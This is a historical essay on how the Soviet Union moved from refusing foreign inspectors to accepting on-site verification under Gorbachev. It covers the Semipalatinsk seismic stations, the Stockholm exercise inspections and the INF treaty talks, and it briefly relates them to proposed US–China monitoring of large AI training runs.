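# Glasnost and the Soviet acceptance of INF and START inspections

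## Soviet secrecy and arms control before Gorbachev

In arms control, verification means judging from monitoring data and other evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. It took up much of the Cold War diplomacy between the United States and the Soviet Union because each government wanted limits on the other's weapons and neither trusted the other to comply. The Soviet government kept foreign inspectors out of its military sites for forty years after 1945, but admitted them under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

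Perhaps this reversal required a change in Soviet politics, or perhaps a closed state (one whose government controls the press, sensitive facilities and most information about both) would have accepted inspectors anyway once a treaty was worth enough to it. The answer matters for current proposals involving China, which is also a closed state. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws on arms control history to examine a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest AI training runs in advance and submit them to monitoring.

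### Terms and treaties

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which work without the other side's help or permission. They intrude very little, but they show only what a sensor can pick up from a distance. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign inspectors to a facility on the inspected state's territory, under agreed rules. In a data exchange, each party declares its weapons, their locations and their technical features, and later updates the declaration. Inspectors who count fifteen missiles at a base have evidence of a violation if the party declared twelve there, but very little evidence if it declared nothing. Deep verification combines data exchange with on-site inspection of military or other sensitive sites.

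The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles. In its final form it allowed each side one regional defence of 100 interceptors, around either the capital or a field of intercontinental missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty also required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of each country's territory and face outward, because a radar deep inland could help direct a missile defence. A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, later broke that rule.

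The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These included the Soviet SS-20, which threatened targets across Europe, and the American Pershing II, which Soviet leaders feared could reach Moscow within minutes. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of July 1991 covered longer-range weapons, limiting each side to 1,600 intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, and to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules.

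### Espionage as the stated reason

The Soviet Union had once favoured inspection. *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), a history of Soviet policy by two Soviet foreign ministry officials, traces the first official Soviet proposal for on-site inspection to a draft treaty of March 1928. Western governments rejected it, and Washington told its delegates in those years that it would not tolerate foreign inspectors.

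Nuclear weapons reversed these positions. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Moscow had no bomb yet and saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead, since controls would fall on Soviet research while American weapons stayed intact. It proposed banning the bomb instead. For years afterwards, Washington wanted inspectors in place before anyone cut weapons, while Moscow wanted the cuts first. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, Soviet diplomats feared that inspectors would gather intelligence on Soviet forces while no disarmament took place.

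At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower presented his Open Skies proposal, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military information and let each other's aircraft fly over their territory. At the buffet that evening, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told him that this would do nothing for disarmament and would merely let both intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that he would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy during the Second World War. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime. Kokeyev and Androsov describe a more specific worry behind the refusal, that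 the photographs would help the United States aim its nuclear weapons when its nuclear superiority made a disarming first strike conceivable.

Washington had also had reservations about inspection four years earlier. The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, a top-secret estimate from 1951, considered a scheme for counting all the forces and weapons of both countries, including atomic weapons. The agency thought the United States could gain more than the Soviet Union in the early phases, because Moscow already knew far more about America than Washington knew about Russia. In later phases, the Soviet Union would probably gain more. The CIA therefore wanted to exclude sensitive research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons. It wanted inspectors to confirm numbers, types and sizes, but not to examine technical specifications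 or performance data. The agency accepted that American inspectors would learn less as a result.

So the fear of inspectors was not unique to the closed Soviet state. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman cite the estimate as early evidence of what they call the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets the other side can exploit. They add that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that the United States would not have considered safe at home, because they were confident that Moscow would refuse and give them the moral high ground. American offers from these decades are therefore rather poor evidence of what Washington would have allowed.

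Khrushchev made a similarly safe offer in 1959, when he proposed that all states disarm completely within four years and then let inspectors go wherever they liked. Inspectors would have had this access only after there were no armed forces left to spy on.

### Three inspections or seven

The talks on a nuclear test ban, which began in 1958, stalled repeatedly over verification because the instruments of the time could not always distinguish the seismic waves of an underground nuclear explosion from those of an earthquake. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the scientists left it unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious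 tremor justified an on-site inspection. Diplomats then negotiated over both points for years.

The Soviet position on inspections went back and forth. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology* (1963), Moscow proposed three a year in August 1960, when the Americans wanted 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev again offered two or three. He seems to have believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had hinted at two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, answered that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, down from twelve to twenty. Kennedy also offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying by inspectors on their way to a site.

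By April 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the Western powers wanted seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev in a joint letter that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve". According to the text in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), the two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. The Western leaders wanted to agree on how an inspection would work before they fixed the quota, while Khrushchev wanted the quota first and expected the rest to follow easily.

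Daley calls each figure a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and the American record supports this. The figure of 20 came from a decision to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections if Moscow agreed on the arrangements, as Burr and Montford show. But he had little room to compromise at home, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing and their opposition in Senate hearings would have doomed a treaty.

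On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer accept even one inspection under a test ban. Harriman assured him that the United States had no thought of espionage. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave alone the bacon lying in the room. When Harriman suggested keeping a man in the room, Khrushchev said the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Yet in the same meeting he offered to admit Western inspectors to posts at railway junctions, ports, airfields and major roads, within agreed zones, to guard against preparations for a surprise attack. When Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, Khrushchev said no. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests,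 the only kind that would have required inspectors.

Moscow's suspicion had some basis. American officials valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to "qualified observers", in Eisenhower's phrase, and in May 1960 the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. But the fear of espionage could cover several concerns. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which has more to do with embarrassment and bargaining power than with stolen designs. A top-secret American paper from 1963, cited by Coe and Vaynman, put military vulnerability first among Soviet concerns, since access to Soviet territory might reveal new targets. The paper also listed the concern that inspectors would form a source of authority on Soviet soil that the leadership did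 not control. A change in the military balance could ease the first concern but not the second, which came from the way the Soviet Union was governed.

### What satellites could count

Reconnaissance satellites let the two governments set aside their dispute over inspections for a while. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections on each side's territory. Moscow rejected the inspections, American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in some of their own production plants either, and the proposal failed. Eight years later the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced their first agreements, known as SALT I. These included an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles that closely resembled the proposed freeze. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success mainly to satellites, although they note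 that a freeze in 1964 would also have locked in a Soviet disadvantage in numbers.

Missile silos are large concrete shafts that take a long time to dig and cannot be moved, so satellites could photograph their construction on repeated passes and analysts could count the finished silos. The photographs could not show whether a silo held a missile. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine launch tubes, and did not count the missiles themselves. They also protected the satellites. The Interim Agreement, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), commits each party not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification and not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification. Moscow had refused to let American aircraft photograph its territory in 1955, but in 1972 it promised not to hinder American satellites that did the same. By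 then it had its own satellites, and it could not have kept the American ones out anyway.

These verification methods did not work for road-mobile missiles. If photographs taken three days apart show similar launchers on two different roads, there may be two launchers or only one that has moved. Crews can also move launchers at night and park them under a roof. The Interim Agreement did not cover mobile intercontinental missiles, although the United States had wanted to ban them because they were hard to verify.

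The SS-20, a mobile missile, brought the problem of verification to Europe. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987) explained that American satellites were counting missile canisters and the garages that housed them, that a tunnel or a medium-sized building could hide the 17-metre missile, and that estimates of spare missiles ran from one to five per launcher. Soviet secrecy about numbers added to the difficulty. Dewey gave the example of Moscow accepting an American estimate of 440 launchers when it really had 800. After a cut by half, the West would believe that 220 remained, when the true figure would be far higher. Dewey was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and had no evidence for the figure of 800. His statement that the Soviets never released data on their weapons also goes too far, because the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, came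 with an agreed list of each side's totals. His underlying point still holds, because a treaty on mobile missiles needed declarations and people on the ground to check them.

### Exceptions to the refusal

Moscow did sign some agreements that allowed inspection. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 let the parties inspect each other's stations in Antarctica, where the Soviet Union had no military secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman take this as a sign that neither ideology nor unfamiliarity with inspection explains the refusals elsewhere. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 likewise opened all installations on the moon to visits, though none existed at the time.

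The 1976 treaty on underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, went further because it provided for access to explosion sites on Soviet territory. Kokeyev and Androsov call these provisions forerunners of on-site inspection, but the treaty remained unratified throughout the period, so they never took effect. In the early talks on a chemical weapons ban, Soviet negotiators accepted the principle of on-site inspection but insisted that each visit be voluntary, which would have let a violator refuse. Before 1985, then, the Soviet Union accepted inspection where inspectors could see nothing important or where it kept the right to refuse them.

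Kokeyev and Androsov find their government's caution understandable in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union was well behind in nuclear weapons. They judge the same position "an anachronism" once the country reached parity with the United States, around 1970, and believe that more effective verification was achievable in that decade. They wrote this while serving Gorbachev's government and had a strong incentive to criticize his predecessors. Still, the dates partly support them, since the military argument against inspectors weakened around 1970 but the policy stayed much the same for another fifteen years.

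### Dates of Soviet political change

Soviet politics changed in several steps between 1985 and 1991, and it matters which steps had already happened when Moscow made each concession. A leadership change brings new people and new aims to the top of a state but leaves its institutions as they were. A political opening is a lasting change in what a state lets its own public know, say and decide.

| Date | Event | Position at that point |
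|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes general secretary of the Communist Party | Leadership change; censorship and one-party rule continue |
| From 1986 | Glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of greater openness about the state's conduct and failings | Wider public debate, within limits that the leadership sets |
| March 1989 | Contested elections to a new Congress of People's Deputies | Many voters can choose between candidates; the Communist Party is still the only legal party |
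| December 1991 | End of the Soviet Union | Russia and the other republics are independent states |

The leadership change and glasnost both took time. Eduard Shevardnadze became foreign minister in July 1985, but two of Gorbachev's other close allies, Aleksandr Yakovlev and Anatoly Chernyaev, reached their key posts only in February 1986. Glasnost has no single starting date. A history of Gorbachev's nuclear policy in the Boston Review says that the leadership first allowed serious press debate about nuclear dangers after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and it places Gorbachev's decision to liberalise the political system around September of that year. A concession from the summer of 1986 therefore falls after the leadership change and at the beginning of glasnost, nearly three years before any Soviet voter could choose between candidates for the new Congress. Glasnost was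 at first only a policy, and the leaders who had granted it could still have reversed it.

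## The first inspections Moscow accepted: test sites and troop exercises, 1986–1988

In the summer of 1986 the Soviet Union let American scientists install instruments near its main nuclear test range, and it told a conference in Stockholm that foreign officers could inspect its army's exercises. Both concessions came more than a year before the INF Treaty and were fairly modest, since neither gave foreigners access to missile bases or weapons factories.

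### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, citing doubts about verification. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov told an American colleague, Frank von Hippel, that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its test range near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Velikhov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and knew Gorbachev well. In *An appreciation*, written after Velikhov's death, von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall the offer as "an astonishing reversal of Soviet government secrecy".

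In May 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed to a workshop in Moscow that the two sides jointly staff seismic stations near the main test site in each country. The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement on 28 May. Cochran describes what followed in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). The NRDC raised about a million dollars in three weeks, its seismologists landed in Moscow on 4 July, and the joint team set up the first station on 9 July. By the end of August there were three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

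The Communist Party leadership closely controlled the arrangement, although Velikhov told reporters that the authorities had agreed to let Soviet scientists cooperate with the Americans independently, according to a press report from that July, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. The Central Committee formally approved the arrangement in *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated 9 July, when the Americans were already at work in Kazakhstan. The resolution accepts a memorandum of 25 June from six officials, including Foreign Minister Shevardnadze, Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov, a deputy head of the KGB, and Yefim Slavsky, whose ministry built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. It also puts Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side.

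Despite those signatures, the Defence Ministry and Slavsky's ministry both opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests, according to Amramina and Pilipenko's (2018) Russian-language history, *The Soviet-American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*. Von Hippel and his co-authors also report strong opposition in the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. In return, the military got a promise that the scientists would switch off the monitors if Soviet testing resumed, as Hoffman (2010) explains in *The Glasnost tours*.

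### What the stations could measure

Soviet testing resumed on 26 February 1987. A few days before each explosion, a military officer flew to each station, where the team shut down and sealed the instruments. An officer returned the day after the test so that the team could restart them. Because the Americans had trouble getting back to all three stations, the equipment was off for about half of the first two months. The scientists also had no access to the test range.

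The shutdowns kept the stations from recording Soviet tests, but Cochran argued that they did little damage. The project was meant to show that a network could detect secret tests under a ban, and the Soviet military had announced the tests that the stations missed to the NRDC. Before 1987 Moscow had not announced its tests at all. When the stations were running, they recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial blasts and American tests in Nevada.

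The recordings of American tests were relevant to a dispute about Soviet compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. The treaty, which the United States had signed but not ratified, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials said that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. They estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the strength of seismic waves at distant stations, but the rock under Nevada absorbs more of this energy than the rock under Kazakhstan. Amramina and Pilipenko report an estimate that, at the same distance, a Semipalatinsk explosion produces waves more than twice as large as a Nevada explosion of equal yield. Judging Soviet tests by the Nevada scale would therefore overestimate their yields.

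Seismic waves travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan lose the same energy as waves going the other way, and Washington knew the yields of its own tests. By recording American tests, the stations could therefore help measure the correction needed to estimate Soviet yields, even if they never recorded a Soviet test. Cochran said in April 1987 that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

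In September 1987 the scientists calibrated the network by setting off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes in Kazakhstan, and all three stations recorded them clearly. The joint team concluded that three stations at that distance could detect and locate explosions of about 0.01 kilotons at the test range. But they could not have monitored the whole country. A government might test elsewhere, or muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Cochran cited an estimate that guarding against muffled tests under a ban on tests above one kiloton would require 25 stations inside the Soviet Union and 15 outside it.

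Most of the participating seismologists whom Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed said they had already known the main results, including the difference in the rock. The project's effect was mainly political. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House of Representatives, which then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union kept its moratorium.

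The Reagan administration obstructed the American half of the project. It told visiting Soviet seismologists that they could not see the proposed station sites in Nevada unless they first attended a nuclear test and a demonstration of the monitoring method that Washington preferred. They declined, received permission to stay for seven days, and worked in California, where they chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples. The Nevada network did not begin work until early 1988. For about a year and a half, the Soviet Union was the more accommodating host, although it also had more to gain from the publicity because it wanted a test ban and Washington did not.

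### The Joint Verification Experiment

CORRTEX, the method Washington preferred, required far more access than the seismometers did. Technicians lower a cable into the ground within a few tens of metres of the nuclear device. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. Foreign monitors using it must therefore work on the test range itself.

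Soviet officials at first objected that the results depended on what the host told the monitors about the rock and the layout of the explosion. Without reliable information, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the method was a poor check on a host that meant to cheat. The officials also didn't want to renegotiate a treaty both countries had already signed. They suspected that the proposal was a delaying tactic, as did Cochran.

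At the Washington summit of December 1987, the American and Soviet governments agreed to test methods of measuring nuclear yields together. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the yield there. The experiment was meant to make it easier to agree on verification for the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, according to the White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the one at Semipalatinsk in September.

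Moscow invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk, and American military transports flew it across Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Such preparations would have been hard to imagine three years earlier. In Nevada, seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists watched from the control room. Both sides remained suspicious, and Troy Wade, an American official who helped negotiate the experiment, says in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that both delegations included intelligence agents.

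The measurements supported the view that Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk had stayed within 150 kilotons. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol to the 1974 treaty. The protocol let each side measure the other's tests, inspect the site of an explosion and use three seismic stations in the testing country. The treaty came into force that year.

Amramina and Pilipenko credit the private project with getting the official talks moving, and Cochran and von Hippel, who took part in it, also give it great weight. It showed that Americans could live and work near the range without obvious harm to Soviet security, and it weakened the charge of cheating. But Washington was already pressing for CORRTEX in 1986, and the official experiment took place largely because Moscow dropped its objections to that method. The seismometers probably made this easier, but they weren't the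 only cause.

### The Stockholm conference and the August dispute

The other concession concerned ordinary troops. In January 1984, the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania had opened a conference in Stockholm on military activities in Europe, aimed at reducing the risk of war by surprise or mistake. An army gathering for an exercise looks much like an army gathering for an attack, so the NATO countries wanted advance notice of exercises and the right to send inspectors when in doubt. The Soviet Union preferred general declarations. Andrei Gromyko, its foreign minister at the time, dismissed on-site inspection as "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence".

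This position outlasted the change of leader. In *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, a study of the Soviet side, Hotta (2021) finds that Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West from the start but had no concrete plan, while Gromyko carried on as before. Gromyko's successor, Shevardnadze, had no diplomatic experience and drew on his colleagues' ideas. He also gave negotiators more discretion, which mattered a good deal in Stockholm because the chief Soviet delegate, Oleg Grinevsky, favoured inspection. Even so, Soviet diplomacy changed less than Gorbachev's speeches in the first half of 1986 suggested, and the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff fought privately over the conference.

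The dispute reached the Politburo in August 1986, according to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on the historian Robert Service. By then Shevardnadze had begun to argue openly with military leaders that the American demands were "harmless enough". Grinevsky told the Politburo that inspection would work in both directions and that Soviet officers would learn important things about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were, and would "see all that shame". The Politburo's political members outvoted him.

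Coe and Vaynman conclude that the generals were protecting their own reputations more than the country's security. Shevardnadze wrote much the same in his memoirs, calling the military's resistance "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". But he was one of Akhromeyev's opponents, and reputation and security are harder to separate than he suggested, because an enemy planning an attack would like to know which divisions are badly run. Khrushchev had made a similar admission about Soviet missiles, whose weakness was certainly a military matter in his day. The most natural reading of the vote is that by 1986 the political leaders no longer thought an attack likely enough to justify keeping the secret.

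On 19 August Grinevsky told the conference that the Soviet Union could accept one or two inspections a year and would not refuse them "until the quota has been used up", the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* reported. At the end of the month Akhromeyev travelled to Stockholm and announced that inspectors could come to Soviet territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* called this the real breakthrough and noted how unusual it was to send the chief of staff. Akhromeyev had argued against inspection, so by making the announcement he also signalled to Western governments and Soviet officers that the army would comply.

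### The Stockholm rules in practice

The conference adopted the Stockholm Document in September 1986, and its rules applied from 1 January 1987. The main ones were as follows.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Advance notice | A state announces exercises of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks 42 days ahead |
| Right to inspect | Any of the 35 states may inspect another's territory in Europe, including the Soviet Union as far as the Urals, if it doubts that state's compliance |
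| Timing | The host replies within 24 hours and admits the team within 36 hours of the request |
| Team | Up to four inspectors, for 48 hours, on the ground, in the air or both |
| Quota | A host need not accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state |
| Refusal | None within the quota; the host may dispute the reasons for a request but may not delay the visit |
| Exclusions | Military installations, other restricted places, and the inside of ships, vehicles and aircraft |

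Moscow gave up more than it had first offered. It had wanted to announce only exercises of more than 18,000 troops, while the West had asked for a threshold of 6,000. It also accepted three inspections a year instead of one or two. The rules covered only Europe, so inspectors could go to Minsk or Kiev but not to Texas. Grinevsky's argument about learning from inspections therefore applied to American forces only if they were stationed in Europe.

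The important change was that Moscow gave up the right to refuse inspections, which it had earlier insisted on wherever inspectors might see something that mattered. A Western government could now choose an area in the western Soviet Union and have officers there a day and a half later. However, the exclusions kept the inspections shallow. Four officers in a helicopter could judge whether a division was on exercise or preparing for war, but they had no right to enter its barracks or look inside its vehicles.

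American officers carried out the first inspection on Soviet soil in August 1987, at an exercise near Minsk. A visit a year later shows how the rules worked. According to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *JPRS Report* (1988), a collection of translated news reports, four West German officers inspected an exercise of about 14,000 Soviet and 500 East German soldiers southeast of Berlin from 12 to 14 August 1988. The East German government approved their request on 11 August, and the officers entered by car 36 hours after making it. Their hosts gave them two helicopters and two cross-country vehicles, and East German officers accompanied them throughout. After 48 hours they went home to write a report for all the signatory states. Their leader, Colonel Otto Grote, told journalists that everyone had been very businesslike, but declined to evaluate the exercise.

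### What Chernobyl changed

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, a month before the seismic agreement and less than four months before Grinevsky's offer. The timing alone does not show that the accident caused either. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout, and the delay embarrassed it abroad. In August a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna an unusually detailed account of the accident. Soviet leaders had seen that attempts at secrecy could fail and make matters worse.

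Velikhov made his offer in Copenhagen six months before the Chernobyl accident, so the accident cannot explain why the offer existed, although it may have helped to get it approved. Velikhov came to the Moscow workshop almost directly from the damaged reactor, where he had been advising on how to stop the release of radiation, and this work must have strengthened his case with Gorbachev. Amramina and Pilipenko consider the accident a turning point, but mainly because it persuaded doubters abroad that Gorbachev was sincere about ending nuclear tests. Hotta concludes that the accident was not the decisive impetus at Stockholm and gives more weight to the struggle between the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff.

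The accident did not end secrecy at home either. During this period, Soviet censors removed articles about alleged violations of the 150-kiloton limit from Western journals in Soviet libraries. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, they removed even articles that defended the Soviet Union.

### A decision made at the top

Very few people took part in these decisions. Hotta attributes the change at Stockholm to Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky, who overcame resistance from the KGB and the military. Gorbachev had made this easier by weakening the generals. At his first Central Committee meeting as leader, he kept Defence Minister Sokolov a candidate member of the Politburo, without a vote, although Sokolov's two predecessors had been full members. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) lists this among the signs that he meant from the start to challenge the military's privileged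 position. Akhromeyev had no seat in the Politburo at all, so the strongest opponents of inspection had no vote when the question came up.

The Soviet public had no say, and no independent newspaper or parliament could examine the terms. Under the resolution on the seismic stations, the party's propaganda department was to publish an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and show one of the stations on television, with interviews with the American scientists. This was more than earlier leaders would have told the public, but the leadership was publicizing a decision it had already made. Glasnost had barely begun, and a change of leadership was enough to produce both concessions.

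The same small group could also refuse a visit. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a secret test range in Kazakhstan where the Pentagon said the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. The lasers could not do this, so a visit would have refuted the charge. But the Central Committee's staff warned that the visitors would quickly notice how old the equipment was. Akhromeyev had raised much the same objection about the army, but this time it prevailed. The Central Committee rejected the proposal within a week, Hoffman writes, and the Americans did not see the lasers until July 1989.

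## How the INF Treaty's inspection rules were agreed

The INF Treaty let American inspectors search Soviet missile bases and live beside a Soviet missile factory. This went far beyond the right to watch troop exercises, which Moscow had accepted in Stockholm. In 1987, Soviet negotiators offered more access than Washington wanted in some respects, and the United States withdrew its own most intrusive demand. The usual account, in which an open United States demanded access and a closed Soviet Union finally gave in, fits the talks fairly well only up to 1986.

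### Missile numbers come first, 1981–1986

In the talks that began in 1981, President Ronald Reagan proposed that both sides give up all their longer-range INF missiles worldwide. Moscow wanted to keep a large SS-20 force while the United States deployed no such missiles in Europe. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles were arriving there. Coe and Vaynman write that Washington had already proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in these years. An official American history, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), dates the specific terms to March 1987. Its brief account of the first talks leaves little doubt that they failed over missile numbers, before the two sides had to settle anything about inspectors.

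The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power, but the Soviet position on verification changed little for more than a year. In April 1985 the Soviet delegation proposed a freeze on deployments that each side would check with its own satellites, although mobile SS-20s were difficult to count from space. In February 1986 the United States presented an outline that included data exchange and on-site inspection. Soviet negotiators called it "premature". In June they refused to set up a separate working group on verification, insisting that the two sides agree on reductions first, even though Soviet public statements about inspection were already favourable by then.

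At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that each side could keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles outside Europe. For the Soviet Union this meant 33 SS-20s, since each carried three warheads. They also agreed in principle to exchange data and to let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed and inspect those that remained. The American side later wrote down its understanding of the verification points, an approach that Shevardnadze called correct, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But in December Soviet negotiators were still avoiding the details.

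Allowing 33 missiles made verification harder than a complete ban would have. A satellite photograph of an SS-20 on a road in Siberia could show one of the permitted 33, so only a full count could prove a violation, whereas under a ban any SS-20 found after the deadline would be proof. American negotiators used this argument repeatedly in the spring of 1987 to press Moscow to give up the last 100 warheads.

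### The decision of 26 February 1987

The Reykjavik summit had failed because Gorbachev offered his concessions as a package. He would sign an INF agreement only if Reagan also accepted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American programme to develop a partly space-based missile defence. Notes of the Politburo (1986) session on 14 October show Gorbachev telling his colleagues to hold to "only the package". Yegor Ligachev, a senior party leader, said he had considered separating the European missiles from the package but decided against it.

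Four months later they did separate them. Aleksandr Yakovlev made the case in a memorandum to Gorbachev on 25 February 1987, according to a summary by the National Security Archive (2019), an American research institute. His main reasons came from American politics. The Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and Moscow had less than two years to reach any agreement with him. Yakovlev also expected the Soviet return to nuclear testing, due the next day, to harm the country's image in Europe, and wanted a new initiative to offset it.

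The Politburo met on 26 February. According to its notes of the session, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Gromyko, by then the head of state, suggested that they might "tear the SS-20s from the package", although he called it a step backwards. Gorbachev's inner circle had probably decided beforehand. Every member present, including Defence Minister Sokolov, spoke in favour, and Gorbachev announced the change two days later.

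Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* gives two other reasons. Velikhov and another physicist, Roald Sagdeev, had helped convince Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work, so he had less need to hold back other agreements because of it. Gorbachev also badly wanted the Pershing II missiles out of Europe, and once described them as "a gun pressed to our temple". The treaty therefore had considerable military value for Moscow, apart from any wish for openness.

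### Competing offers of access

On 12 March 1987 the United States presented its verification terms. The two sides would exchange detailed data and update it, and inspectors would visit declared sites at short notice and monitor some facilities continuously. Inspectors could also make short-notice visits to undeclared sites where one side suspected the other might be hiding missiles. The label "anytime, anywhere" somewhat exaggerated this access. By June the American text set a quota for visits to suspect sites and limited them to facilities the two governments owned or operated.

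Soviet leaders responded with offers that sounded even broader. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz in Moscow on 14 April that he would accept a deeper verification regime than the Americans had prepared for. Two weeks later the Soviet negotiator Alexei Obukhov called for "verification and inspection everywhere", including factories, depots, test ranges and military bases in third countries, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal* reported. Yuli Vorontsov, who headed the Soviet delegation, said the American plan would take inspectors only to the factory gates, while Moscow's would let them inside.

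The Soviet draft treaty of 27 April offered less than these statements had suggested. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, it did not provide for inspections of suspect sites or inspections to check the initial data. It went further than the American text in other places, for instance by covering private factories. This was partly because the Soviet state owned its missile plants, while private companies built most American missiles. A rule limited to government facilities would therefore have opened far more of Soviet industry than of American industry.

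Savranskaya and Blanton write that Moscow surprised the Americans that spring by accepting "any time and place" inspection. The draft treaty contradicts this claim on suspect sites. According to the agency's history, the Soviet delegation was also unable to explain key parts of its own position as late as June, when it had presented only one article on verification and no inspection procedures. The agency wrote this history for the Senate committee considering the treaty and had some reason to present the inspection rules as an American achievement, but the gaps in the Soviet text are hard to dismiss as bias.

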